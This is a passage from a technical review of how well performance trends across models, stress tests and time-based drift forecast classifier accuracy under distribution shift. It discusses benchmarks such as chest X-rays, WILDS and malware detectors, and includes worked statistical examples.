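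The second condition is the most restrictive. Sanyal and colleagues argue that their bound holds even if the shift has only a slight tendency to lower the score. In their simulation, however, the relation was negative only when the average shift pointed within about 45° of the direction that lowers the score fastest. Miller and colleagues' proof of a positive linear relation uses a random direction, which would be close to 90° away, so the two results are compatible. Which one applies depends on whether the shift targets the features that the classifier memorised.

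### Benchmarks that can't detect spurious features

A positive relation across models on a benchmark may only mean that spurious features still help after the benchmark's shift. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many patients with collapsed lungs already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment, and the model relied on the tube. If such patients at a second hospital also tend to have tubes, testing there will not reveal the problem, and models that rely on the tube may even score best.

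*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) calls such a benchmark misspecified and derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), describes a condition of this kind in words: the shift must reverse the association between the spurious feature and the label, or make the feature a sufficiently noisier predictor of the label. In the review example, a test set at $\gamma = 0.8$ meets this condition, but one at $\gamma = 0.4$ does not, because using sentiment still helps there.

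When the conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears, so a strong rising line is evidence that a benchmark does not meet them. Salaudeen and colleagues found such a line in most of the datasets they examined from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used collections. They recommend giving priority to benchmarks without one. But the absence of a line is not enough to show that a benchmark meets the conditions, because a small test set or large differences between seeds can also scatter the points.

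A misspecified benchmark can still give good forecasts. If patients in deployment have chest tubes as often as those in the benchmark, and for the same reasons, the linear relation across models will hold there too. But that relation is not evidence that the models don't rely on the tubes.

### Opposite trends within one test set

A single rising line can also combine a group of examples on which better models do better with another on which they do worse. Suppose 60% of a shifted test set belongs to group A and 40% to group B:

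| Original accuracy | Group A | Group B | 60% A, 40% B | 90% A, 10% B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75.0% | 60% | 69.0% | 73.5% |
| 85% | 72.5% | 70% | 71.5% | 72.3% |
| 90% | 70.0% | 80% | 74.0% | 71.0% |

For each extra point of original accuracy, accuracy falls by half a point on group A and rises by two points on group B. The slope on the whole test set is $0.6 \times (-0.5) + 0.4 \times 2 = 0.5$, and the three models lie exactly on a line. That line holds only for this mix of groups. If group A makes up more than 80% of the deployment data, the slope is negative, even though no model's accuracy on either group has changed.

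Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find groups like A without knowing in advance what defines them. The method first trains hundreds or thousands of varied models and records which of them classify each shifted example correctly. It then searches for a subset of $S$ examples on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with original accuracy, with both on the probit scale. Trying every subset is impossible, so each example $j$ gets a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and gradient descent minimises

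$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{orig}},\, \text{acc}_{s}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2.$$

Here $\text{acc}_s$ is the weighted accuracy on the shifted examples, and the second term keeps the total weight close to $S$.

The team applied the method to seven shifted test sets. This table gives the largest subset they found for each with a correlation of −0.3 or lower:

| Shifted test set | Correlation, all examples | Size of subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
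|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday objects | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue images, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife photos | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

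The subset exceeds half of the test set only for the chest X-rays. For the sketches and hospital 5, the rank correlation is positive, so a few unusual models may explain the negative figure. Salaudeen and colleagues say their conclusions are the same with rank correlations, but the table supports this for only some of the datasets.

The tissue images are from Camelyon17, the dataset on which Teney, Lin and colleagues found inverse correlations. The strong positive correlations here come from 944 models that vary much more in architecture and training than theirs. The sign of the correlation on a single dataset can therefore depend on which models the researcher includes.

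### Could the subsets arise by chance?

With tens of thousands of examples and far fewer models, a search will almost certainly find some subset with a negative correlation, even if every model's mistakes are random. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore used 60% of the models to select the subset, 20% to tune the search and the remaining 20% to calculate the correlations in the table. A subset that reflected only the random mistakes of the first 60% would not have a negative correlation in the last 20%.

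Similar models could still share quirks, so the team repeated the test with different architecture families for selection and evaluation. The correlations became weaker, but the conclusions held. Random subsets kept strong positive correlations at all but the smallest sizes. The subsets that OODSelect found at different sizes overlapped more than expected by chance. In the chest X-rays, 68% of the selected images had a label for less common conditions of the pleura (the lining of the lungs), compared with 61% of all images.

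These controls make chance an unlikely explanation for the large negative correlations, but they don't show that spurious features are the cause. Errors in the test labels would have a similar effect. If an image has the wrong label, a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong, and this would be just as true of new models.

The team tried to rule this out by looking at the most frequently misclassified examples, where the correlation was usually near zero. For many of the smaller sets it was exactly 0.00, probably because every model got every example wrong, which leaves no variation to correlate. Among the 7,500 hardest chest X-rays, the correlation was −0.44. Asking experts to relabel a sample of the selected images would be a better test.

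The evaluation used new models but the same images, so it also can't show how often a real deployment will look like one of these subsets. The subsets don't affect every kind of model in the same way. For networks trained on images and text and used without further training, accuracy on the selected examples rose with original accuracy, with correlations of at least 0.62. Salaudeen and colleagues caution that this is not evidence of robustness, because both sets of images may have been equally familiar or equally unfamiliar to those networks.

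### What to check before relying on a fitted line

The easiest check is to plot each training run separately, with a point for every checkpoint, and to include models that the developer would normally discard for low original accuracy. If the points bend downwards at the top, a line fitted to all of them will give misleading predictions for the models with the highest original accuracy, which are the ones the developer wants to forecast. Comparing models that fit every training label with models that stopped training earlier is also useful, especially if many labels are unreliable.

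The next step is to split the shifted test set by any available information, such as hospital, device or diagnosis, and fit a line to each group. If the slopes differ, the developer can combine the groups in the proportions expected in deployment, as in the last column of the example with groups A and B. Without such information, the developer can use OODSelect, but it needs many models. The correlation stabilised only after about 610 models for the tissue images and 1,010 for the everyday objects. Salaudeen and colleagues have released their subsets, so users of those benchmarks don't need to repeat the search.

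A developer with two shifted test sets can also check whether robustness to one predicts robustness to the other, using the partial correlation from *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*. If $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the two shifted accuracies, and $r_{01}$ and $r_{02}$ are their correlations with original accuracy, the partial correlation is

$$\frac{r_{12} - r_{01}\,r_{02}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{01}^2)(1 - r_{02}^2)}}.$$

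With $r_{12} = 0.8$ and $r_{01} = r_{02} = 0.9$, the partial correlation is −0.05. Accuracies on the two test sets are strongly correlated, but a model that does better on one than expected from its original accuracy is no more likely to do so on the other.

Even a small labelled sample from deployment is a useful check on the forecast. With 200 examples and an accuracy of about 75%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a forecast that is off by 10.

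## Do stress tests predict performance in real deployment?

Stress tests have predicted real performance well when they simulated the specific change that later occurred in deployment, and much less reliably when they used a general-purpose corruption instead. A sweep forecasts accuracy only on its own family of distributions $P_\delta$. If the deployment distribution is outside that family, a better-fitting line won't help, so the useful evidence comes from comparing synthetic shifts with real ones.

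### Simulated scanners and real scanners

In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, a team at Imperial College London trained classifiers to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from one scanner manufacturer, then tested them on X-rays from another. They also tested the classifiers on simulated images to see whether the results would have predicted the change in performance.

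A generative model simulates a different scanner by encoding an X-ray as latent variables, then decoding them with the scanner label changed. Reusing the latent variables largely preserves the patient's anatomy. The model can also change the patient's recorded sex, or both attributes at once, in the same way. Each change gives only one shifted test set, so these tests do not vary a shift parameter over a range.

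The team used three network architectures with three seeds each. They trained every combination separately on images from each of two manufacturers, which gave 18 classifiers, and on images from patients of each recorded sex, which gave another 18. They measured performance by average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. Because precision depends on prevalence, they matched the real test sets to the original ones by age group and share of pneumonia cases. For comparison, they altered the original images with five standard perturbations, such as blur and higher contrast, each at a fixed strength.

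When the scanner changed, the simulated and real changes in performance had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best perturbation. Performance fell on images from one manufacturer, Philips, and rose on images from the other, IDC. The simulated images correctly predicted the direction of the change for every classifier. When recorded sex changed, the correlation was 0.85 and the predicted direction was right in 83% of cases. When both attributes changed, the correlation was 0.95 and the predicted direction was always right.

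The team repeated the scanner test on mammograms, with nine classifiers of breast density and three new scanners. The correlation was weaker (0.69). Tests on simulated images predicted the direction of the change in performance correctly in 96% of cases, but underestimated the size of the drop, particularly for the Senograph 2000D.

This table gives each forecast's mean absolute error, in percentage points of average precision for X-rays and of AUROC for mammograms. The last column uses the perturbation that did best in each row, which a tester could not have known in advance.

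| Real test images | Simulated images | Best perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays, Philips | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| X-rays, IDC | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| X-rays, male patients | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| X-rays, female patients | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| X-rays, Philips and male | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| X-rays, Philips and female | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| X-rays, IDC and male | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| X-rays, IDC and female | 3.2 | 8.3 |
| Mammograms, Senograph 2000D | 3.1 | 3.3 |
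| Mammograms, Lorad Selenia | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Mammograms, Clearview CSm | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The perturbations had two disadvantages. The classifiers had already been trained on images with random blurring and colour changes, so similar changes in the test did little harm. A perturbation also gives the same forecast for every new scanner, so it can't predict which scanners will cause more trouble.

### What the correlation of 0.93 leaves open

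The pooled results are not independent, because they share architectures, training procedures and test images, so the team reported no significance tests. The 18 results for scanner changes on chest X-rays cover only two such changes, and the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between those two.

The paper also reports Kendall's $\tau$, which supports this reading. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Nine classifiers were tested on each of two changes of scanner, so 81 of the 153 possible pairs contain one classifier from each group of nine. If one whole group got worse and the other improved, a test that predicts both directions correctly will rank all 81 of these pairs correctly, giving $\tau = 81/153 = 0.53$ on average even if it ranks the other 72 at random. The reported value is 0.49,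 so there is no sign that the simulated images could be used to predict which of the nine classifiers would perform best with a given scanner. For recorded sex, $\tau$ was 0.70, which requires at least some correct ranking within the groups.

The team trained the generator on images from the target scanners, though not on images of the test patients. A hospital buying an entirely new type of scanner would therefore first have to collect images from it, but would not have to label them for pneumonia. The method also relies on an assumed causal graph. The team note that changing a patient's recorded sex may also change correlated features of the image, such as how the X-ray was taken.

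### What invariance guarantees

Contrastive tests, such as replacing "Mexican" with "Indian" in a restaurant review, measure whether predictions change, not how accurate they are. Veitch and colleagues prove a theorem that connects the two. Let $Z$ be something that should not affect the prediction, such as a review's sentiment, and let $X(z)$ be the input that would have arisen if $Z$ had been $z$. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

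$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z',$$

apart from cases with zero probability.

The theorem concerns a training distribution $P$ and a target distribution $Q$ with the same causal structure and the same share of each label. They may differ in the non-causal association between $Z$ and the label $Y$. This association can come from confounding, where $Z$ and $Y$ share a cause. For example, people who review books may be more cheerful and also quicker to mark reviews as helpful. The association can also come from selection, as when a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews.

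Among all invariant classifiers, the one with the lowest expected loss on $P$ then also has the lowest expected loss on $Q$. This holds for squared error and cross-entropy under any one of three conditions:

1. The label causes the input, as when a product's category influences what reviewers write.
2. The input causes the label, there is selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious.
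3. The input causes the label, there is confounding but no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the part of the input that $Z$ does not affect has an additive effect on the label.

"Purely spurious" means that, given $Z$ and the part of the input that $Z$ does not affect, the rest of the input gives no further information about the label. The third condition requires additivity because the confounder could otherwise change how the input affects the label. If detail made reviews more helpful for books but not for shoes, a classifier trained mostly on book reviews would learn the wrong relation for shoes.

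Under the first condition, an invariant classifier is equally accurate on $P$ and $Q$, for the same reason that the right penalty can flatten the line in the product-review sweep.

Passing a perturbation test guarantees much less than the theorem does. The theorem is about the best invariant classifier, but a useless classifier that gives every input the same answer passes every such test. A real test covers only some of the possible changes. Veitch and colleagues swapped positive and negative adjectives from fixed lists, so a classifier could pass by ignoring those adjectives while still responding to sentiment expressed in other ways. The theorem also does not cover deployments where the labels become more or less common or reviewers start to write differently.

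Invariance can be the wrong goal. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which is more helpful. An invariant classifier has to ignore that detail because sentiment influenced it, although the detail would be useful in every deployment. In a second theorem, Veitch and colleagues show that the best invariant classifier does not, in general, have the lowest worst-case loss over the possible targets. It does have the lowest if the conditions of the first theorem hold, the features that $Z$ influences add no information about the label, and every value of $Z$ occurs with more than one label.

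Without pairs of altered inputs, a developer can only check a statistical consequence of invariance, such as whether predictions are independent of $Z$ among examples with the same label. A classifier can pass this check without being invariant, for instance if the data lack some values of $Z$. The X-ray classifiers are an extreme case because each was trained on only one manufacturer's images. A developer could not use that training data to check how the classifier would respond to another manufacturer's images.

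### From artificial corruptions to natural shifts

In 2020, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes in images rarely carried over to natural ones. The correlation between models' effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and on image corruptions was only 0.24, and the correlation between ImageNetV2 and adversarial attacks was −0.05.

Both figures are for averages over many synthetic shifts, and Taori and colleagues say that a specific synthetic shift might still predict performance on a specific natural one. For example, accuracy on brightness changes and Gaussian blur was more closely related to accuracy on re-collected datasets, but training on either gave models little effective robustness on those datasets. There were exceptions for other shifts, such as a combination of two augmentation methods that gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, the set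 of artistic renderings.

Later work has compared artificial weather with real weather. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. They applied the 15 corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich at severity 3 and compared the scores with those on real photographs taken at night or in rain, snow or fog:

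| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy on average. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because they correlate raw scores instead of effective robustness. If each of the two scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on ordinary photographs, that alone would make the scores correlate at 0.76 with each other. The comparison helps a developer choose among models, but it is weak evidence that robustness itself carries over.

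In the results for individual corruptions, similarity to a real condition in name or appearance was a poor guide to how well a corruption predicted performance in that condition. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, and artificial snow predicted performance in real snow well despite looking different from it. Even when the correlation is high, a tester can't tell from it which severity level corresponds to a real snowfall, and would need to know that to forecast deployment performance from a sweep.

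### Calendar time as a shift parameter

The time since the training data were collected is a shift parameter that increases in every deployment, and the developer always knows its value. If accuracy fell by a constant amount each year, it would be easy to forecast.

Luu, Khashabi and colleagues estimated such rates for eight language tasks in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021). They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on text from one period at a time. For each test period, they calculated how many points each model lost compared with one trained on text from that period, and fitted a least-squares line to these losses. They then averaged the slopes over the test periods.

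The F1 score for guessing a US politician's party from a tweet fell by 7.72 points per year of separation, with a correlation of 0.98 between the drop in score and the separation. For predicting the star rating of a Yelp review, the rate was only 0.26 points per year and the correlation was 0.30. The other six tasks had correlations between 0.74 and 0.93.

These lines come from classifiers trained on different periods and tested on the same one, not from one fixed classifier tested on different periods. Luu and colleagues chose this design because some years' texts are harder to classify than others. It isolates the effect of old training data, but a deployed classifier's score also falls in harder years. The party classifier trained on tweets from 2015 scored 91.4 on that year's tweets and 48.4 on those from 2020. A classifier trained on 2020 tweets scored only 78.0 on the 2020 test, so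 about 30 points of the 43-point fall came from old training data and 13 from 2020 being a harder year.

Over five years, the published rate implies a loss of 38.6 points, which is close to 43 only because two errors partly cancel. The rate leaves out the 13 points, but it overstates by 9 points the loss from using old training data on newer tweets. It overstates this loss because it also averages in models tested on tweets older than their training data, which did worse. The classifier trained on 2020 tweets scored 45.8 on tweets from 2015, compared with 91.4 for the classifier trained on 2015 tweets.

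Luu and colleagues did not test whether a slope from early years predicts performance in later years. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) confirms the yearly trend with T5, another family of language models, and describes it as linear. But models trained on one month of news did relatively well on news from the same calendar month in other years. A developer who fits a line to the first six months after training could therefore mistake a seasonal change for a lasting decline.

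Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022), in *Building for Tomorrow*, argue that performance over a short period can be extrapolated to a longer one. They trained classifiers on single years of tweets or book reviews, tested them on every other year, and averaged the scores for each gap between training and test year. On tweets about gender equality, even the best language model lost more than 10% over five years. On book reviews, performance on later years stayed stable or improved, probably because reviewers' vocabulary became less varied.

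None of their experiments fits a line to the short gaps and checks it against the long ones. The average for each gap also covers different pairs of years. In a dataset covering 2014 to 2019, five pairs of years are one year apart, but only one pair is five years apart. If 2019 was an unusually hard year, the average curve would drop at the end even if no classifier's decline had sped up.

The decline can't stay linear over long periods. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained classifiers to tell male from female students in US yearbook portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. As the gap between training and test years grew, accuracy fell and then levelled off near 50%, which is chance. The convolutional networks started highest, at up to 93%, but declined fastest, and their curves eventually crossed those of other models. The best convolutional network still averaged 79%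 on later years, compared with 62% for the simplest network, which declined most slowly. A slow decline is therefore not enough reason to choose a model.

The same study found much smaller losses for sorting scientific papers into subject categories. Most types of model lost about 3 points of AUROC on papers from later years, probably because the pretrained network they shared already encoded the topics well.

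### Malware detectors

Malware is a harder case because malware writers adapt to the detectors. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) measured the trend in the monthly F1 scores of ten Android malware classifiers. They used the Theil–Sen slope, the median of the slopes between all pairs of months, which a few unusual months hardly affect. Over 30 months ending in December 2024, the slope was negative for every classifier and every random seed, even though they updated the classifiers each month with newly labelled apps. The decline was mild on a second dataset and absent on two others. A rate of decline measured on one dataset is therefore poor evidence about the rate on another.

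The decline can also start late. *MARD* (2026) reports that an existing detector that adapts to new malware kept an F1 score of about 90% from 2017 to 2019 but scored 71% in 2021. A line through the first three years would have been nearly flat and would have overestimated the 2021 score by almost 20 points. By contrast, in *DRIFT* (2026), even models trained on 2023 data to detect malware-generated web domains got much worse within one or two years.

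Performance sometimes recovers over time. In *LAMDA* (2025), an Android malware benchmark, F1 scores were higher in 2019–2022 than in 2018. *McNdroid* (2026) reports that detectors trained on apps from 2013 did not always do worse in the later of two test periods. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) suggests this may happen because malware authors reuse old variants, which an old detector still recognises.

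Calendar time stands in for whatever else changed over the period. In one test reported in *Better Call Graphs* (2025), harmless apps made up 84.9% of the first half of the test set and 32.7% of the second. A change in prevalence like this can change F1 even if the detector classifies harmless and malicious apps each as accurately as before.

Measuring the change in the data directly has not reliably predicted performance. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) compared several drift measures with the change in periodically retrained detectors' accuracy over the next two months. The better measures had average correlations of only about 0.2. With two-week periods, the highest was 0.11.

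### Testing a forecast on past years

Unlike most shift parameters, time lets a developer test the forecasting method before relying on it. With labelled data from 2016 to 2025, the developer can train a classifier on 2016, fit a line to its accuracy from 2017 to 2019, and compare the forecast for 2021 with its actual accuracy that year. Repeating this with later starting years gives a set of forecast errors. These are a better guide to the uncertainty than the scatter around any single line, although there will be few of them and some will share test years.

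The Area Under Time, a common metric defined in *TESSERACT* (2024), can't replace this check because it is essentially a classifier's average performance over the test period. A detector that stays at 80% has the same score as one that falls steadily from 100% to 60%, but a developer should expect very different results from them next year.

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) describes a method that predicts a probability distribution for each model's future scores, including those of models that have not been trained yet. The method learns from the past scores of models trained at different times. A developer can use its predictions to weigh the expected loss from keeping an old model against the cost of training a new one.

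## When does extrapolating beyond the tested range fail?

Extrapolation fails when performance beyond the tested range depends on something that made no difference within it. More measurements inside the range can't rule this out, so every forecast for a larger shift requires an assumption about how tested and untested shifts are related.

### What a sweep leaves open

Suppose a tester knows a classifier's exact accuracy at every shift up to $\delta = 3$ and wants to forecast its accuracy at $\delta = 4$, where a share $m$ of the inputs never occur at any tested shift. Two other classifiers could agree with the original on every input that could occur in the tests, with one always right on the new inputs and the other always wrong. All three would have the same test results, but the accuracies of these two would differ by $m$ at $\delta = 4$. The test results alone therefore can't narrow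 the forecast to an interval smaller than $m$. If 30% of the inputs are new and the classifier gets 90% of the familiar ones right, its accuracy could be anywhere from 63% to 93%.

In a mixture shift between groups the tester has already measured, $m$ is zero. The contents of each group also stay the same by definition, and this assumption links tested proportions to untested ones. For blurred photographs, $m$ is close to 1, because hardly any image at one blur level is identical to an image at another. The measurements alone don't rule out a fall in accuracy from 80% to 0% between two neighbouring levels. Testers don't expect such a fall because they believe the classifier treats similar images similarly.

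*Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) makes the same distinction between reweighted data and inputs outside the training support, and looks for structure in the training data that would make prediction possible for those outside inputs. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, sort the usual assumptions into three kinds: a formula that holds everywhere, a limit on the shape of the curve, or a known mechanism such as a physical law. If the assumption is strong enough and true, a model can predict at any distance from the training data. For example, *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) proves that some models generalise to test distributions arbitrarily far from the training data, provided that the function's values on the observed inputs determine its values everywhere else.

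Predictions can also fail in gaps inside the tested range. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) describes networks whose training inputs took only the values 0 and 1. All of them predicted well at those two values, but their behavior in between differed from one another.

### Equal fits, different forecasts

The epidemic model that D'Amour and colleagues use to illustrate underspecification is a clear case, because the formula is exactly right and the forecast can still be badly wrong. In a population of $N$ people, $S$ are susceptible, $I$ are infected and $R$ have recovered:

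$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\frac{I}{N}S, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\frac{I}{N}S - \frac{I}{D}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{I}{D}.$$

Early case counts reveal only the growth rate, $\beta - 1/D$. The peak depends on a different combination, $R_0 = \beta D$, the number of people whom each early case infects. Solving the equations for the moment when $I$ stops rising gives the share of people infected at the peak:

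$$\frac{I_{\max}}{N} = 1 - \frac{1 + \ln R_0}{R_0}.$$

For an epidemic that starts out growing at a rate of 0.1 per day in a population of one million, these three parameter pairs fit the early counts equally well:

| Days infectious, $D$ | Transmission rate, $\beta$ | $R_0$ | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.1 | 4,300 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 63,000 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 3.0 | 300,000 |

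A clinical study of how long patients stay infectious would help the forecaster choose between the rows, but more precise counts of early cases would not. The study would fix $D$, and the growth rate would then give $\beta$. D'Amour and colleagues note that the models behind real policy decisions use outside information of this kind.

Their network with random first-layer weights shows that a trained predictor can have the same problem. A small shift in the mean of the inputs can triple one copy's error and hardly affect another's, even though the two copies have equal in-distribution error. The functions they compute differ almost as much as that error allows. The team chose the direction of the shift using the first copy's random weights, so a sweep of the second copy along this direction would not predict the first copy's error. This is a worst case, since there is no reason to expect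 a real deployment to shift in the direction that most harms a particular network.

Large differences between networks also occur under shifts that don't target a particular network. On *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of handwritten Tamil characters, ConvNeXt, EfficientNet and RegNet had accuracies of 97.8%, 97.8% and 97.7% on clean images. With the same noise added for all three, their accuracies were 97.8%, 84.7% and 68.4%.

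D'Amour and colleagues found something similar with linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. People tend to inherit certain variants together, which makes the variants in each cluster nearly interchangeable as predictors. The team built 1,000 models that used different variants from each cluster. All did about equally well on British participants in a large health study, but their errors varied far more on the other participants. The rank correlation between the models' errors on the two groups was only 0.135.

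### Outputs that drift towards a constant

Accuracy can't fall along a straight line forever, and how neural networks handle unfamiliar inputs helps explain where it levels off. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text networks on eight datasets. As the inputs became easier to tell apart from the training data, the networks' outputs tended to move towards a constant, usually close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, that prediction is each class's share of the training data, such as 10% each for ten equally common classes.

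The team traced this to how the layers process unfamiliar inputs. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant, called a bias. The weights respond strongly in only a few directions, and the features of training examples lie mostly along them. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside those directions, so the multiplication shrinks them, and the effect builds up from layer to layer. Near the end of the network, the biases largely determine the output. Kang and colleagues measured this shrinkage under rotation and noise, and in a larger network tested on sketches. They also prove that, in a simplified class of deep networks, features outside a single direction in any layer lead to small outputs.

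A two-class example shows what this does to a sweep. Suppose 10% of the training patients were sick, and write the log-odds that the classifier assigns to "sick" as

$$s\,u - 2.2,$$

where $u$ is the evidence from the input, $s$ is the fraction of it that survives the layers, and −2.2 is the log-odds of a 10% chance. A typical sick patient has $u = 6$ in this invented case. The classifier gives this patient a 98% chance of being sick at $s = 1$, 69% at $s = 0.5$ and 40% at $s = 0.3$. It starts to miss such patients when $s$ falls below about 0.37. If most sick patients are similar, a gradual loss of signal therefore produces a sudden loss of recall. Overall accuracy levels off at 90% if 10% of the test patients are sick, but at 50% if half of them are.

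If two classes are equally common and the classifier favors neither, shrinking the evidence would lower its confidence without changing its decisions. Accuracy would fall only once distortion outweighed the remaining evidence, so confidence can start to drop well before accuracy does. The accuracy curve is flat at first, then steep, then flat again near chance. Extrapolating a line from the flat beginning overestimates later accuracy, while extrapolating from the steep middle eventually underestimates it.

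Cross-entropy loss should level off too if the outputs settle at the class shares. With ten equally common classes, it would approach $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. However, *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) recounts earlier results that suggest otherwise. Networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, become linear along any straight path far enough from the origin, and can be arbitrarily confident there. For every input, the network then predicts the class whose score rises fastest, so accuracy still levels off, but the loss keeps growing.

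The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different inputs. The proofs about ReLU networks apply to inputs that grow without limit, whereas a corrupted photograph still has pixel values in the normal range. For an unbounded measurement, such as a laboratory result recorded in the wrong units, the linear behaviour described in the proofs may be more relevant.

Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. When they altered images of digits to fool a classifier, its outputs moved further from the constant. The outputs of a network that predicted age from photographs of faces moved towards the constant as the images got blurrier, but away from it as the images gained random bright and dark pixels. The network predicted higher ages for the noisier faces, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The team does not yet know which properties of a shift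 determine whether outputs move towards the constant.

### Thresholds and reversals

Performance can also drop abruptly when the shift removes a feature that the classifier needs. Blurring an image with a Gaussian of standard deviation $\sigma$ pixels multiplies the contrast of stripes spaced $p$ pixels apart by $\exp(-2\pi^2\sigma^2/p^2)$. For stripes 8 pixels apart, 73% of the contrast remains at $\sigma = 1$, 29% at $\sigma = 2$ and 6% at $\sigma = 3$. A classifier that needs at least 10% of the original contrast to detect the stripes would show no loss at $\sigma = 1$ or $\sigma = 2$, but would lose the feature completely at $\sigma = 3$.

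Published sweeps contain sharp drops that a line fitted to milder severities would miss. *COD10K-C* (2026), a benchmark for finding camouflaged objects, reports that the scores of two networks fell sharply between blur severities 3 and 4, and interprets this as the point where texture stops being useful. Uneven spacing between the severity levels could also contribute. In *SwordBench*, CLIP's accuracy visibly declined only from severity 3 under Gaussian noise and severity 4 under shot noise, which imitates the grain of low-light photographs. A tester who stopped one level before the decline would have fitted a nearly flat line in either case.

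The effect can also change direction, as when the laboratory-test model's loss first fell and then rose as testing increased. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested nine models that answer questions about images, using low, middle and high severities of each corruption. Glass blur, which distorts an image as if through frosted glass, did the most harm at the low setting and the least at the high one on both of the benchmark's datasets. For many other corruptions, harm also did not rise steadily with severity. Fitting a line to these results would be a mistake even within the tested range, because how bad an image looks to a person is a poor measure of how hard it is for the model.

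### Two shifts at once

Real deployments often combine shifts, and separate sweeps can't show how they interact. For small shifts in two parameters, accuracy is roughly

$$A(\delta_1, \delta_2) \approx A(0,0) + b_1\delta_1 + b_2\delta_2 + c\,\delta_1\delta_2.$$

Sweeping one parameter keeps the other at zero, so the last term is zero and the measurements can't be used to estimate $c$. In the earlier normal model, for instance, two shifts that each lower accuracy from 97.7% to 84.1% on their own lower it to 50% together. Adding the two drops would give a forecast of 70.5%.

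*Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) varied both the strength of the noise in CIFAR-10 images and the size of the noisy region. The error rate barely changed across ten noise levels when the region was small, but rose sharply with the noise when it was large. In *BoTTA* (2025), the best of several methods had an accuracy of 79.9% on images with one corruption and 39.1% on images with three. If its accuracy on clean images had been 90%, one corruption would have lowered accuracy by about 10 points on average, and a linear forecast for three would have been about 60%. Both experiments used networks that adjust themselves to the test data, so the figures might differ for a fixed predictor. The corruptions in BoTTA's combinations may also have been harsher than average.

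In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained over 100,000 models on 168 pairs of original and shifted data. They found that combined shifts typically hurt performance more than single shifts did, but there were exceptions.

Testing every combination is rarely possible. With 15 corruptions at five severities, there are 2,625 ways to combine two different corruptions, even ignoring order. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) counts blur followed by noise separately from noise followed by blur. It covers all 30 ordered pairs of six corruptions and a sample of the longer sequences, 160 combinations in total. A tester with a particular deployment in mind can choose far fewer, such as snow with motion blur for a car's camera in winter.

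### Different shifts that look the same

In the mental-health survey, the relation between answers and treatment changed while the answers looked the same. Even a visible change in the inputs may not show what has happened to that relation. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) demonstrates this with a small model.

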